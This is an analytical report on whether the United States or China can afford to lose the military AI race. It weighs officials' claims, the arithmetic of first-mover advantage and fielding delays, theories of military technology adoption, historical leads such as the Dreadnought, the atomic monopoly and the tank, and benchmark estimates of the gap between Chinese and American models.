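# Can the United States or China Afford to Lose the Military AI Race? First-Mover Advantage and Deployment Scale

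## The claim that neither power can afford to lose

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both are building it into their armed forces. American companies train most of the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Chinese companies follow close behind, mainly with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Department of War ("the Pentagon" for short), as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, runs the American military effort. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use the term "intelligentization" for their effort to rebuild their units and ways of fighting around AI.

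Officials and analysts in both the United States and China say that their side cannot afford to lose the military AI race. They usually say this to argue against slowing down, so it matters what they mean by losing.

### Who makes the claim

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has made the starkest version of this claim. On 8 September 2026 he told an audience in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He said that if China pulled away in AI, nothing else would matter, and even the large American defence budget would not protect the country. He concluded that the United States cannot pause, because China will not. Bloomberg's reporters thought his remarks were aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

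In a second talk the same day, in Dallas, Bessent argued that China could not overtake the United States. El Financiero's *EU advierte que ‘no habrá pasado mañana’ si China toma delantera* (2026) reports his reasoning. He said Chinese companies rely on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and he compared this to copying a classmate's homework, which never earns the higher mark. The two talks are consistent only if the danger lies in an American pause. As long as American work continues, a rival that can only copy will not pull ahead, and the catastrophe he described in Washington is remote.

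Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, makes the claim about the armed forces. "There is no prize for second place in the global race for AI dominance," he said in a statement on the launch of GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The statement was printed in The Western Journal's *Pete Hegseth Announces New Military Platform*. In *On Science and Technology Posture*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, Michael (2026) described his task as guaranteeing American forces "a decisive and overwhelming advantage in any domain of warfare". That aim goes well beyond not losing, and a Chinese planner who takes it literally has a reason to think that China cannot afford to lose either.

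Xi Jinping's public language is drier. On 30 July 2026, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on military modernization. According to Xinhua's official account, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), Xi called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technology and for gradually building an "intelligentized military system", with all of it judged by combat power. The account does not mention the United States or a race.

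Writers for PLA Daily, the PLA's own newspaper, describe the stakes, which Xi does not. In an explainer for the troops, *军营理论热点怎么看2026丨怎么看加快先进战斗力建设*, Long, Yin and Sun (2026) tie success or failure in military competition to "advanced combat power" and warn that whoever clings to old ideas will lose the initiative. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), also in PLA Daily, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that once armies put a technical advance to military use, it changes the way they fight almost by force, often against their commanders' will, which implies that no military can choose to stay out. Outside the government, Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, comes closest to Bessent's tone. He told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", as reported in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins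 AI'*.

Qi Haotian, who teaches international studies at Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that "neither side is willing, or likely, to appear weak" in military AI, whatever restraint the two governments profess. Each fears falling behind, takes the other's new deployments as pressure, and spends more in response. Scholars call such a spiral a security dilemma when both sides only want to keep what they have. Qi thinks the AI case is worse because Washington and Beijing also hope the technology will shift the balance in their favour.

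### The usual comparison of strengths

Most people who compare the two countries credit the United States with better technology and China with better means of putting technology to use. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, gave an early and full American statement of this view in *AI Is Already at War* (2023). She listed universities, venture capital, open politics and the ability to attract foreign talent as American advantages. China's advantages, in her account, were a government that can direct resources wherever it likes and military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. She thought few experts would trade the American advantages for the Chinese ones.

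Michael gave much the same list at a December 2025 forum, transcribed in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025). He said that the four leading AI companies and the most advanced chips are American. He worried that China can set a national priority from the top down, combine its data sets faster than the United States can, and put more people to work on AI research.

Chinese authors give a similar account from China's side. In *同题异解* (roughly "same question, different answers"), the journalist Qiu Bing (2026) begins by conceding that the United States leads in chips, capital, cloud computing and research talent. He points out that China's State Council conceded much of this in its 2017 AI plan, which admitted gaps in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips, basic software and top talent. In Qiu's phrase, the United States keeps raising the ceiling of what AI can do, while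 China keeps lowering the threshold for using it. His examples of use are phones, cars, factories, shops, offices and schools, which Chinese writers call "application scenarios", or application settings in plainer English.

In an interview with Yang and Wang (2026), Shen Jianguang, chief economist of the online retailer JD.com, credited China's confidence in the trade war to its technological strength, which he said rests on an enormous supply chain and home market. Such a supply chain is called an industrial chain, the full set of suppliers a country has at home, from raw materials to finished product. Shen added that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers already use AI. Some Americans also acknowledge China's industrial advantage. Noah Kenney, a consultant interviewed by Svab for The Epoch Times, said that American companies could not build their own advanced hardware at scale without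 Chinese suppliers.

American and Chinese writers broadly agree on the comparison, which gives it some credibility, since a Chinese writer has little to gain from praising American chips. But talent is listed as a strength of both countries. Flournoy expected China to produce nearly twice as many doctoral candidates in science and engineering as the United States by 2025, and Qiu reports that about 38% of top AI researchers took their first degree in China while about 59% work for American institutions. Whether talent is an American strength depends on whether one counts where people study or where they work.

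A bigger difficulty is that the claim is about armed forces, but nearly everything in the comparison describes an economy. A factory that uses AI to inspect car doors does not help a submarine crew. Flournoy connects the two through military-civil fusion, under which the PLA can call on Chinese companies "whenever it likes". But having that power does not show that the PLA uses it well.

### What military AI covers

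"Military AI" is a loose term for at least five kinds of work, and a country can be good at one and poor at another.

Intelligence analysis is the oldest of these military uses of AI in daily practice. Analysts once had to watch thousands of hours of drone and satellite video to find a column of tanks or a mobile missile launcher. According to Flournoy, a model trained to recognize such objects searches the same footage in seconds or minutes and sends an alert when a new one appears.

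Decision support means helping commanders and their staffs plan and choose. Michael's main example is the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order, the document that sets out every unit's tasks. Such an order ran to more than 2,000 pages and had taken six to nine months to write. Nine writers using the new tools finished one in six weeks. The order was for an exercise, and Michael did not say whether it was good.

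Autonomous weapons find, follow or attack targets with little human steering. World Journal's *建軍99年 習近平推進AI智能軍事體系 加強無人技術作戰應用* describes a possible example that Chinese state television showed in the summer of 2026, a four-legged "machine wolf" carrying rockets. In the footage, it covered a practice landing alongside drones, unmanned boats and soldiers. Footage of an exercise cannot show how autonomous the machine is.

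In cyber operations, AI searches software for weaknesses that an attacker can exploit or a defender can repair. Anthropic, an American AI company, says its model Mythos is highly adept at this, and in April 2026 the company was letting only a few chosen organizations use the model, as Bloomberg reported in the Miami Herald.

In logistics, Flournoy writes, programs read the sensors on ships and fighter jets and predict which part will need maintenance and when, so that more of the fleet is ready at lower cost.

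In two of these five examples, the corps order and Mythos, a frontier model does the work. Video search and maintenance use models built for one narrow job, so a lead in frontier models may matter little for them. Both Qi and Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, instead sort the uses by level of war. Speaking at the same forum as Michael, Paparo said AI steers drone swarms at the tactical level, searches large amounts of data for targets at the operational level, and helps leaders understand and decide faster than the enemy at the strategic level. Qi adds that the danger of escalation grows from the tactical level to the strategic.

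### Four meanings of "losing"

Losing the military AI race could mean that a country's best models are weaker than its rival's, that it has fewer working systems in service, that it loses a war, or that its rival gains a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the country can no longer resist or deter it. These meanings differ greatly, but people switch between them without saying so.

In 2025 the four leading AI companies, by Michael's count, were all American, but the Pentagon hardly used their models. It had about 80,000 AI users before Michael took office, according to the Department of War's *Senior DoW Tech Official Says Department AI Use Up 1,775%* (2026), or under 3% of a workforce of some three million. Michael said at the Reagan forum that the department was "vastly under utilizing AI" compared with the general public. Within a year the number of users had grown by about 1.42 million.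 American models had been at or near the front the whole time. The change was in deployment scale, meaning how many units, users and tasks a military has equipped with working AI. The new user count still slightly overstates the Pentagon's adoption. The 1.4 million users of GenAI.mil wrote 65 million prompts in its first five months, or about nine a month each, and many of those were for reports, letters and computer code.

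Long and colleagues describe an older case. The British theorist J. F. C. Fuller argued in 1920 that tanks would decide wars, but the British army took little notice. Heinz Guderian put the idea into practice in Germany, and German armoured forces led the world at the start of the Second World War. The Soviet army then beat them with its own doctrine, deep operations. Long and colleagues conclude that whoever keeps up with new military theory wins the initiative. The same history also shows that winning the initiative is not enough to win the war, since Germany was the first to use tanks well but lost, and Britain finished on the winning side despite having fallen behind.

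Their second example comes from the fighting between Iran and the United States and Israel. By their figures, Iran's Shahed-136 drone costs $20,000 to $50,000, and the Patriot missile a defender may fire at it costs up to $4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much. Some drones still got through. A PLA newspaper has its own reasons to dwell on an American weapon's poor performance, and the favorable cost ratio did not win Iran the war. Still, Iran imposed heavy costs on opponents with better technology.

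Losing a war also differs from facing a rival with a decisive advantage. The United States lost in Vietnam, but nobody could dictate terms to it afterwards, because its territory and nuclear forces were as safe as before. At least in theory, a rival could also gain a decisive advantage without fighting a war. Qi describes a future in which AI enables the stronger country to find and destroy the other's nuclear weapons. The weaker country would then have lost its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

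The speakers used different meanings. Bessent was talking about models in April 2026, when he said that American AI was only three to six months ahead, and about decisive advantage in September, when he said that there would be no day after tomorrow. Michael's line about second place concerned systems in service, since it accompanied a new tool for office staff. Xi's instructions to the PLA also concerned systems in service.

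The claim that neither power can afford to lose is close to true by definition if losing means falling under a rival's decisive advantage, but it looks doubtful if losing means having the weaker models. Bessent and Michael both say that China has the weaker models. Qiu reports that the lead in models changed hands several times before March 2026, when the best Chinese model was narrowly behind. China has not lost a war or its nuclear deterrent as a result of trailing. The argument therefore depends on whether trailing in models leads to trailing in fielded systems, and whether that in turn leads to defeat or helplessness.

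### Whether it is a race at all

A military AI race has no obvious finish line, because an army that fields a better targeting system this year has to improve it again when the enemy adapts. The main reason to expect one is the belief that AI will soon match or exceed human intelligence across the board. On this view, Qiu explains, the sensible course is to put money, chips and electricity into the strongest possible model, since whoever builds it first may gain unimaginable economic and political power. Someone who doubts that belief expects a long competition in which the lead can change hands, and so has much less reason to treat second place as fatal.

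The two countries may also have different goals. Qiu argues that leading American companies concentrate on general intelligence while Chinese policy puts more weight on industrial productivity, although some Chinese companies pursue general intelligence as well. Horacio Rozanski, head of the defence contractor Booz Allen, told the Reagan forum that there are three contests: for the best technology, for global adoption, and for the most effective use in national security. He thought the United States was ahead in the technology and China was "going all in" on adoption.

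There is no agreed measure of which country is ahead. Among Svab's ten specialists, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute said that the United States was winning "by every conceivable metric", but others were less sure, pointing to China's factories and power supply. Qiu cites Stanford University's AI Index, which had the best American model only about 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Such tests do not measure performance in combat, and Qiu warns that they also leave out chips, reliability and original research.

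Much of the evidence about the military part of the contest is not public. Michael told the House in May 2026 that eight American companies had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's Secret and Top Secret networks, where outsiders will have no user counts. China publishes its total defence budget but no figure for AI, and foreigners learn about PLA systems largely from parades, procurement notices and television films like the one with the machine wolf. Each government compares its own programmes, whose faults it knows, with a guess about the other's.

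Beijing also objects to the word "race" on political grounds, and says it seeks no AI arms race with anyone. Qi, who reports this position, still uses the word because he thinks both sides' behaviour fits it. He fears that the two countries will "win the race but lose security", meaning that each could reach all its technical goals and still be more exposed to a sudden war than when it began.

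## How a technical lead becomes a military advantage, and how it fades

A more capable model in an American laboratory doesn't help an American destroyer until someone installs it on the ship. First-mover advantage is the military gain from having a capability before the rival has it or can counter it. To get that advantage, a country must complete a sequence of steps, and it can fail at any of them.

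Suppose a company trains a model that can find camouflaged missile launchers in satellite pictures. It becomes a military capability only after the armed forces buy it, connect it to their secret imagery, check how often it is wrong, train analysts to use it and decide who acts on its alerts. The advantage lasts until the rival has a similar system in service or a way to counter it, such as better decoys. The leader has to use that time to win a battle, deter an attack or force a concession. Meanwhile, the rival tries to catch up through its own research, copying or theft.

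### The arithmetic of a lead

Whether the country with the better model also fields it first depends on a gap and two delays. The model gap is the number of months between one country's best model reaching a level of ability and the other's reaching it. A fielding delay is the number of months between a capability existing in a laboratory and trained military units using it. If the clock starts when the leader's laboratory has the capability, the leader's units have it after the leader's own fielding delay. The rival's units have it after the model gap plus the rival's fielding delay. Subtracting one from the other gives the leader's time advantage:

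time advantage = model gap + rival's fielding delay − own fielding delay

The table below treats the United States as the leader. All its numbers are illustrative, in months, and none of them measures either military.

| Model gap | Chinese fielding delay | US fielding delay | US time advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 24 | −2 |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | +10 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | +4 |
| 8 | 18 | 24 | +2 |

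If the United States takes 24 months to field a new model and China takes 18, China fields first by two months, even though the United States is four months ahead in the laboratory. Halving the American delay would put the United States ten months ahead in fielding. To get the same lead through better research alone, American companies would have to widen their laboratory lead from four months to sixteen.

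If two militaries both take three years to adopt AI, the one whose laboratories are four months ahead still fields it four months earlier. But when adoption takes years, a small percentage difference in speed can erase that lead. If the rival takes 36 months and the leader takes one-eighth longer, the leader loses four and a half months, which is more than its lead. A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, calls a model lead of three to six months effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Long delays alone do not quite support that conclusion. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official whom The Cipher Brief interviewed, puts the point better. He says that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster, has the operational data and is willing to use them in real work.

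The formula leaves out countermeasures. If Chinese forces can field a decoy that defeats an American targeting system six months after first encountering it, a ten-month advantage lasts six months at most.

It also leaves out deployment scale, because it gives only the date when the first units have a capability. In a hypothetical case with the table's ten-month American lead, American forces equip five units a month from month 12, and Chinese forces equip fifteen a month from month 22. By month 27, five months after China starts, each side has 75 equipped units, and from then on China has more.

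### Why some leads last longer than others

Political scientists disagree about how hard it is for a military to adopt a new technology, and so about how long each delay should be. Michael Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, set out adoption-capacity theory in his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Adoption capacity is the money and organisational change that a military can muster to adopt an innovation. The money needed depends on the price of the hardware and whether a commercial market is already paying to develop it. The organisational change needed depends on how much the innovation upsets a military's idea of its main task or the standing of its senior people.

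Expensive innovations therefore stay with rich countries, while disruptive ones threaten the country that was best at the old way of fighting. Horowitz illustrates this with the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but had the world's best battleships and at first wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used the carrier as a floating airfield that could strike on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed.

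Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applies the theory to AI. If military AI grows out of commercial AI, he expects it to spread quickly and leave little first-mover advantage. Armies with systems of similar quality would then compete on numbers. If the most important uses have no civilian counterpart, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, he expects rivals to find them hard to copy, so the first to adopt them would gain more. Even image recognition, which has many civilian uses, needs extra protection against jamming and deception before soldiers can rely on it.

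Horowitz also points out that training an algorithm takes a great deal of computing hardware, but running it takes far less. A country that obtains a trained model therefore skips the step that needs the most hardware. Some of his 2018 article is now dated, because he was writing about AI built for a single task and thought more general systems might be a long way off. His distinction between commercial and military scenarios has held up better. The commercial models on GenAI.mil fit the first, while battle-management software would fit the second.

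In both scenarios, Horowitz expects organisation to decide the contest among the great powers. He notes that Project Maven, the American programme for searching drone video by algorithm, was fairly easy to adopt because it threatened no prestigious branch of the forces. By contrast, the US Navy tested the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously and might have led to a stealthy armed aircraft. For its next carrier drone, the Navy instead bought a refuelling aircraft to support piloted jets.

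Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two brothers who study military technology, think copying has become harder. They argue that weapons have become so complex that a rising country no longer saves time and money by free-riding on the leader's research, contrary to what they describe as the usual assumption. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares Imperial Germany, which built battleships to match Britain's, with China, which was struggling to match American fighter jets when the paper was written. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they compare German imitation from 1890 to 1916 with Chinese imitation from 1991 to 2018. Each country had about a quarter of a century, and only Germany caught up.

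Much of what a follower needs is tacit knowledge, which engineers and operators acquire by practice and cannot fully explain. In an essay for War on the Rocks, the brothers quote Ashton Carter, a former US Secretary of Defense, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, agrees that their argument holds for the most advanced weapons. But he objects in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that many important weapons, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master. China has also built many more stealth fighters since 2019, which weakens the brothers' main example, although outsiders cannot tell how well those aircraft would perform against American ones.

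The Gillis' argument applies more strongly to the system around an AI model than to the model itself. A stolen file of trained parameters will run on any sufficiently powerful computers, but a navy that stole one would still have to connect the model to its radars and missiles and teach its crews when to distrust it.

### Invention against use

Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University puts less weight on invention than the Gillis do. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity. These keep improving and have uses across the economy, but they pay off fully only when people change other machines and methods to suit them. *Tomorrow’s Electricity* (Wellisz 2024) summarizes his argument that countries rise more by spreading such technologies widely than by dominating a few leading industries. In the late nineteenth century,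 Germany had the famous chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories and pulled ahead in productivity. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy. Ding attributes the difference largely to training that produces many competent engineers rather than a few exceptional ones.

The book concerns economies, but Ding and Dafoe (2021) had already applied the idea to military power in *Engines of Power*, using electricity as their case. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces through many small improvements, reaches its full effect late, and adds to military power indirectly by making industry more productive. Industry first used the electric dynamo in the 1870s, but American manufacturers saw the full gain only in the 1920s, after they had redesigned their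 factories around electric motors. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the advances of the early 2010s, Ding and Dafoe expect its largest military effects to arrive as late as the 2050s, though they allow that adoption may be speeding up.

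A technical lead's indirect effect on military power, through industry, can be enormous. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), China had about a third of world manufacturing output in 1790 and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62% and China 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. That shift took over a century, so it offers little guidance for next year's defence planning, but it shows how much a country can lose by falling behind slowly.

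Ding and Dafoe also predict that militaries gain most when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in the new technology. They compare Britain and Russia in the First World War. The Russian army promoted electrical research and training, but Russia had a weak electrical industry and few skilled people. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans could read Russian marching orders sent by radio, and took about 100,000 prisoners. To rule out poverty or officers' hostility to new technology as the explanation, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, and find Russia much closer to Britain there. The check is clever, but Russia's best submarines depended on German engines, and the test relies on one technology.

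In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a debate about Ding's book, Daniel Drezner objected that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that governments cannot plan for effects that take decades. David Kang thought Japan had failed to overtake the United States mainly because it was too small. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per head to match total American output. Ding replied that power depends on efficiency as well as size. In the early 1990s Japan reached about 85% of American output per head and 71% of total output, while China's total is now around 65% of America's.

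Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to put AI into wide use, contrary to the usual view that China is better at applying technology. He cites American strengths in software engineering, companies' use of software and the training of AI engineers. Qiu and others who credit China with the settings in which to apply AI looked more at factories, cars and phones. Both sides may be right about the evidence they chose, but neither kind of evidence shows which armed forces will learn faster.

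### When ideas cross borders within months

Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain at West Point's Army Cyber Institute, argued in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute that the time a rival needs to copy an AI breakthrough has shrunk from years or decades to months or even weeks. American laboratories publish detailed technical reports, companies release open-weight models, and researchers move between countries. Within weeks of a Meta model leaking in March 2023, outside programmers had produced versions that followed instructions, ran on smaller computers or handled images. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which combined techniques from Western research with its own work under tight limits on computing power. Other Chinese laboratories built on R1 within months.

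Dotterrer contrasts this with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, but only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium and precision equipment are scarce and governments can block their sale. The chips that train and run AI models are commercial goods, and some have got past American export controls. He still expects compute (chips and data centres) to matter, along with engineers who can fit a general model to a particular military problem. Their knowledge is tacit and specific to their organisation, so it does not spread the way algorithms do. If the United States cannot keep its discoveries to itself, its advantage has to come from fielding them faster.

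This makes delay more dangerous than it looks. While an American model is being tested, a rival can study the published methods behind it or download an open-weight model of similar ability. If a military is slow to adopt its own country's inventions, an enemy may field them first.

### Where the theories conflict

The theories address different parts of the formula. Dotterrer thinks the model gap will stay small because ideas spread. The Gillis think the rival's fielding delay will be long because integration is hard to copy. Horowitz warns that the leader's own delay may be long because past success makes it attached to old methods. Ding and Dafoe expect delays of years or decades on both sides and think civilian industry will determine which side's is shorter. Most of these claims can be true at once. A Chinese competitor could obtain an American company's algorithm in three months, the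 PLA could need three years to build it into a warship, and the US Navy could need four.

Horowitz thinks commercial technology might even out military power, since everyone can buy it. Ding and Dafoe answer that an army needs more than a purchased dynamo to electrify, and that a follower with weak industry can fall further behind as uses of a technology multiply. Their reply is strong for most countries but weaker for China, which has a large AI industry of its own. Their theory also leaves open how large a difference in industry has to be before it affects military performance in battle.

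Dotterrer also disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about timing. He counts in weeks and they count in decades, mostly because he is timing the arrival of an idea and they are timing the remaking of a whole force. But Ding and Dafoe also rely on the precedent of electric motors, which AI may not follow because it can write much of the software needed to install more AI, while motors could not redesign a factory. Wei and Solingen, who took part in the debate on Ding's book, ask whether AI is a special case because it could drive its own spread. If so, the lag that Ding and Dafoe expect would shorten, most for software work and least for work that needs new ships, new laws or new habits of command.

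### Three earlier leads

HMS Dreadnought joined the Royal Navy in December 1906. It had ten heavy guns of one size and steam turbines for speed, and it outclassed every battleship afloat. The idea was not secret. Farley points out that Japan and the United States had it first and that the ship combined existing technologies. But Britain built faster, and Germany's first ship of the type, Nassau, did not enter service until October 1909, which gave Britain a 34-month lead.

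The Dreadnought gave Britain a lead of less than three years, and Britain fought no naval war in that time, so it never tested the advantage in battle. The ship also made the large fleet of older battleships that had kept Britain safe less valuable, which let Germany compete from a more equal start. Britain stayed ahead by building more of the new ships and improving them. By 1914, according to Ding and Dafoe, about half its battle fleet had electrical systems that let one director fire a ship's guns together. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, Britain had 28 battleships of the new type and Germany had 16.

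American strategists often compare the US-China rivalry to the Anglo-German arms race. In *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, for example, Bellin (2023) portrays China as the rising power frustrated by limits on its expansion and the United States as the established leader reluctant to adapt.

The American atomic monopoly lasted longer, 49 months from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Soviet spies shortened the monopoly, and Horowitz cites their theft of the design as an example of how a country copies a technology with no commercial source. Until its own test, the Soviet Union had no comparable weapon with which to retaliate.

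The United States used the atomic bomb against Japan within a month of first testing it, but gained much less from it against the Soviet Union. During the American monopoly, communists seized power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The American stockpile was small at first, and atomic war would have been far out of proportion to either event. The monopoly may have deterred something worse, though nobody can prove it. It lasted about four years and did not let Washington dictate terms to Moscow.

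Britain invented the tank but lost its lead. British troops first took tanks into battle on the Somme in September 1916. Germany withstood them mostly with field guns, armour-piercing bullets and wider trenches, and built only about twenty tanks of its own main design before the war ended in 1918. At Cambrai in November 1917, more than 400 British tanks broke through the German line, but the British lacked the reserves to exploit the gap, and German counter-attacks soon recovered most of the ground.

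Britain was the only country with tanks when it first used them at the Somme in 1916, but by 1940 all the major armies had them. Horowitz notes that in the Battle of France both sides also had trucks, radios and aircraft that could support ground troops. Germany won because it combined these in blitzkrieg, a fast-moving method that the British and French could not counter in time, and the British army had to evacuate from Dunkirk.

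### Which of them AI resembles

Commercial AI looks most like the tank in 1940. Both countries can get capable models, much as the armies of 1940 all had tanks, and a modest difference in quality may matter less than a better way of using them. The comparison favours neither country in advance, but it suggests that planners in each should worry more about the rival's military exercises and training than about its models' test scores.

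Like the Dreadnought, AI may devalue weapons the leader already owns. Horowitz raises the possibility that swarms of cheap, networked weapons could make small numbers of expensive ships and aircraft vulnerable. The United States has invested more in such ships and aircraft than any other country. An American lead in AI for these swarms could therefore help make the American fleet less valuable, as Britain's new battleship did to its old ones. The outcome might again depend on which country can build more of the new weapons.

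The atomic bomb is the right comparison for people who fear a decisive advantage. A government might hold its lead for years if it could keep advanced chips from its rivals as it can enriched uranium, but Dotterrer gives good reasons to doubt that any government can. Even then, it would have to use its lead better than the United States used its 49-month nuclear monopoly. The best argument that it could is that a powerful AI may help to design a better AI, so a short lead could grow instead of shrinking, whereas a bomb does not help anyone design the next bomb. Horowitz thought in 2018 that a country was unlikely to get so far ahead in general AI that it could consolidate its position before others caught up, and the case for treating a lead of months as a matter of survival depends on his being wrong.

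Ding and Dafoe would object that a battleship, a bomb and a tank are all single weapons, and that scholars have focused too much on these. They point to a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, that does not mention electricity. Navies adopted searchlights, radios and fire control each at a different speed and against different resistance, so no navy won or lost the race to electrify on a particular day. Armed forces will probably adopt AI just as unevenly. A military might start using maintenance software within months but take ten years to trust an autonomous weapon, and it could lead its rival in one while trailing in the other.

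## The American lead in models, chips and researchers

American companies led on most broad tests of AI models through the middle of 2026, but estimates of their lead ranged from a couple of weeks to eight months. The size of the lead matters because slower fielding by the American military can erase a four-month lead but only part of an eight-month one.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. From 1 January to 28 May, the best open-weight model available trailed by an average of four months, counting back to the last date when the leading model of the time was not clearly better. The average lag was three months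 between January 2023 and October 2025.

This comparison of open-weight and closed models also gives a rough measure of the Chinese lag, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. In Epoch AI's May data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6. Qwen 3.6 Max, a closed model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 150.2.

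The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

Kimi K2.6 shows how much the measured lag depends on the definition. Moonshot released the model on 20 April 2026. It outscored GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released in November. It was therefore five months behind counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, when the frontier passed its level, and eight and a half months behind counting from the release of GPT-5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, the blogger scaling01 points out that both methods distort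 the lag, because companies release models every few weeks or months and ability rises in jumps. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's models and measure the distance between the lines.

The open models were 8 index points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the lag is nearly seven months rather than four.

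Epoch AI's direct comparison of American and Chinese models, which runs from 2023 to about the end of 2025, also found an average gap of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch treated two models as equal only if they were within one point of each other, a stricter test than the 5% rule. The average also includes an early period when Chinese companies were much further behind. None beat GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release.

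The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the smallest estimate in circulation of the American lead in models. It puts the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one and calls the gap "effectively closed". The scores come from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464.

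The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the lower rating, but that percentage means very little because a chess-style rating has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without any vote changing. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. Measuring the gap in months is more useful. The top American rating was 1,405 in February 2025 and rose by 98 points over the next 13 months, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, 39 points equals about five months of progress, which agrees fairly well with Epoch's figures.

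Most voters' questions are also too easy to separate two very good models. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies can test several versions of a model on Arena and improve their ratings by training on data from the site. A high rating may therefore partly reflect tuning for Arena.

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's newest open-weight model. CAISI (2026) judged it to be about eight months behind the frontier, one of the longest recent estimates of the lag. DeepSeek's own results, from different tests, implied a lag of about two months. On GPQA-Diamond, a published set of advanced science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The gap was wider on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, where DeepSeek's model scored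 44% and OpenAI's scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, the scores were 46% and 79%.

A developer can tune a model to published tests, either deliberately or by accident when the questions turn up in the training data. This is much harder with tests that outsiders haven't seen. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but it committed to its list of tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to check that it was running the model properly. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by people who run their own benchmark, similarly concludes from other data that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post also cautions that some hosting companies run open models badly, which could lower those models' scores on private tests.

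Two Chinese models released in the summer of 2026 did better. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that only two newer American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked above Kimi K3 in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. The same article quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who titled his own report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

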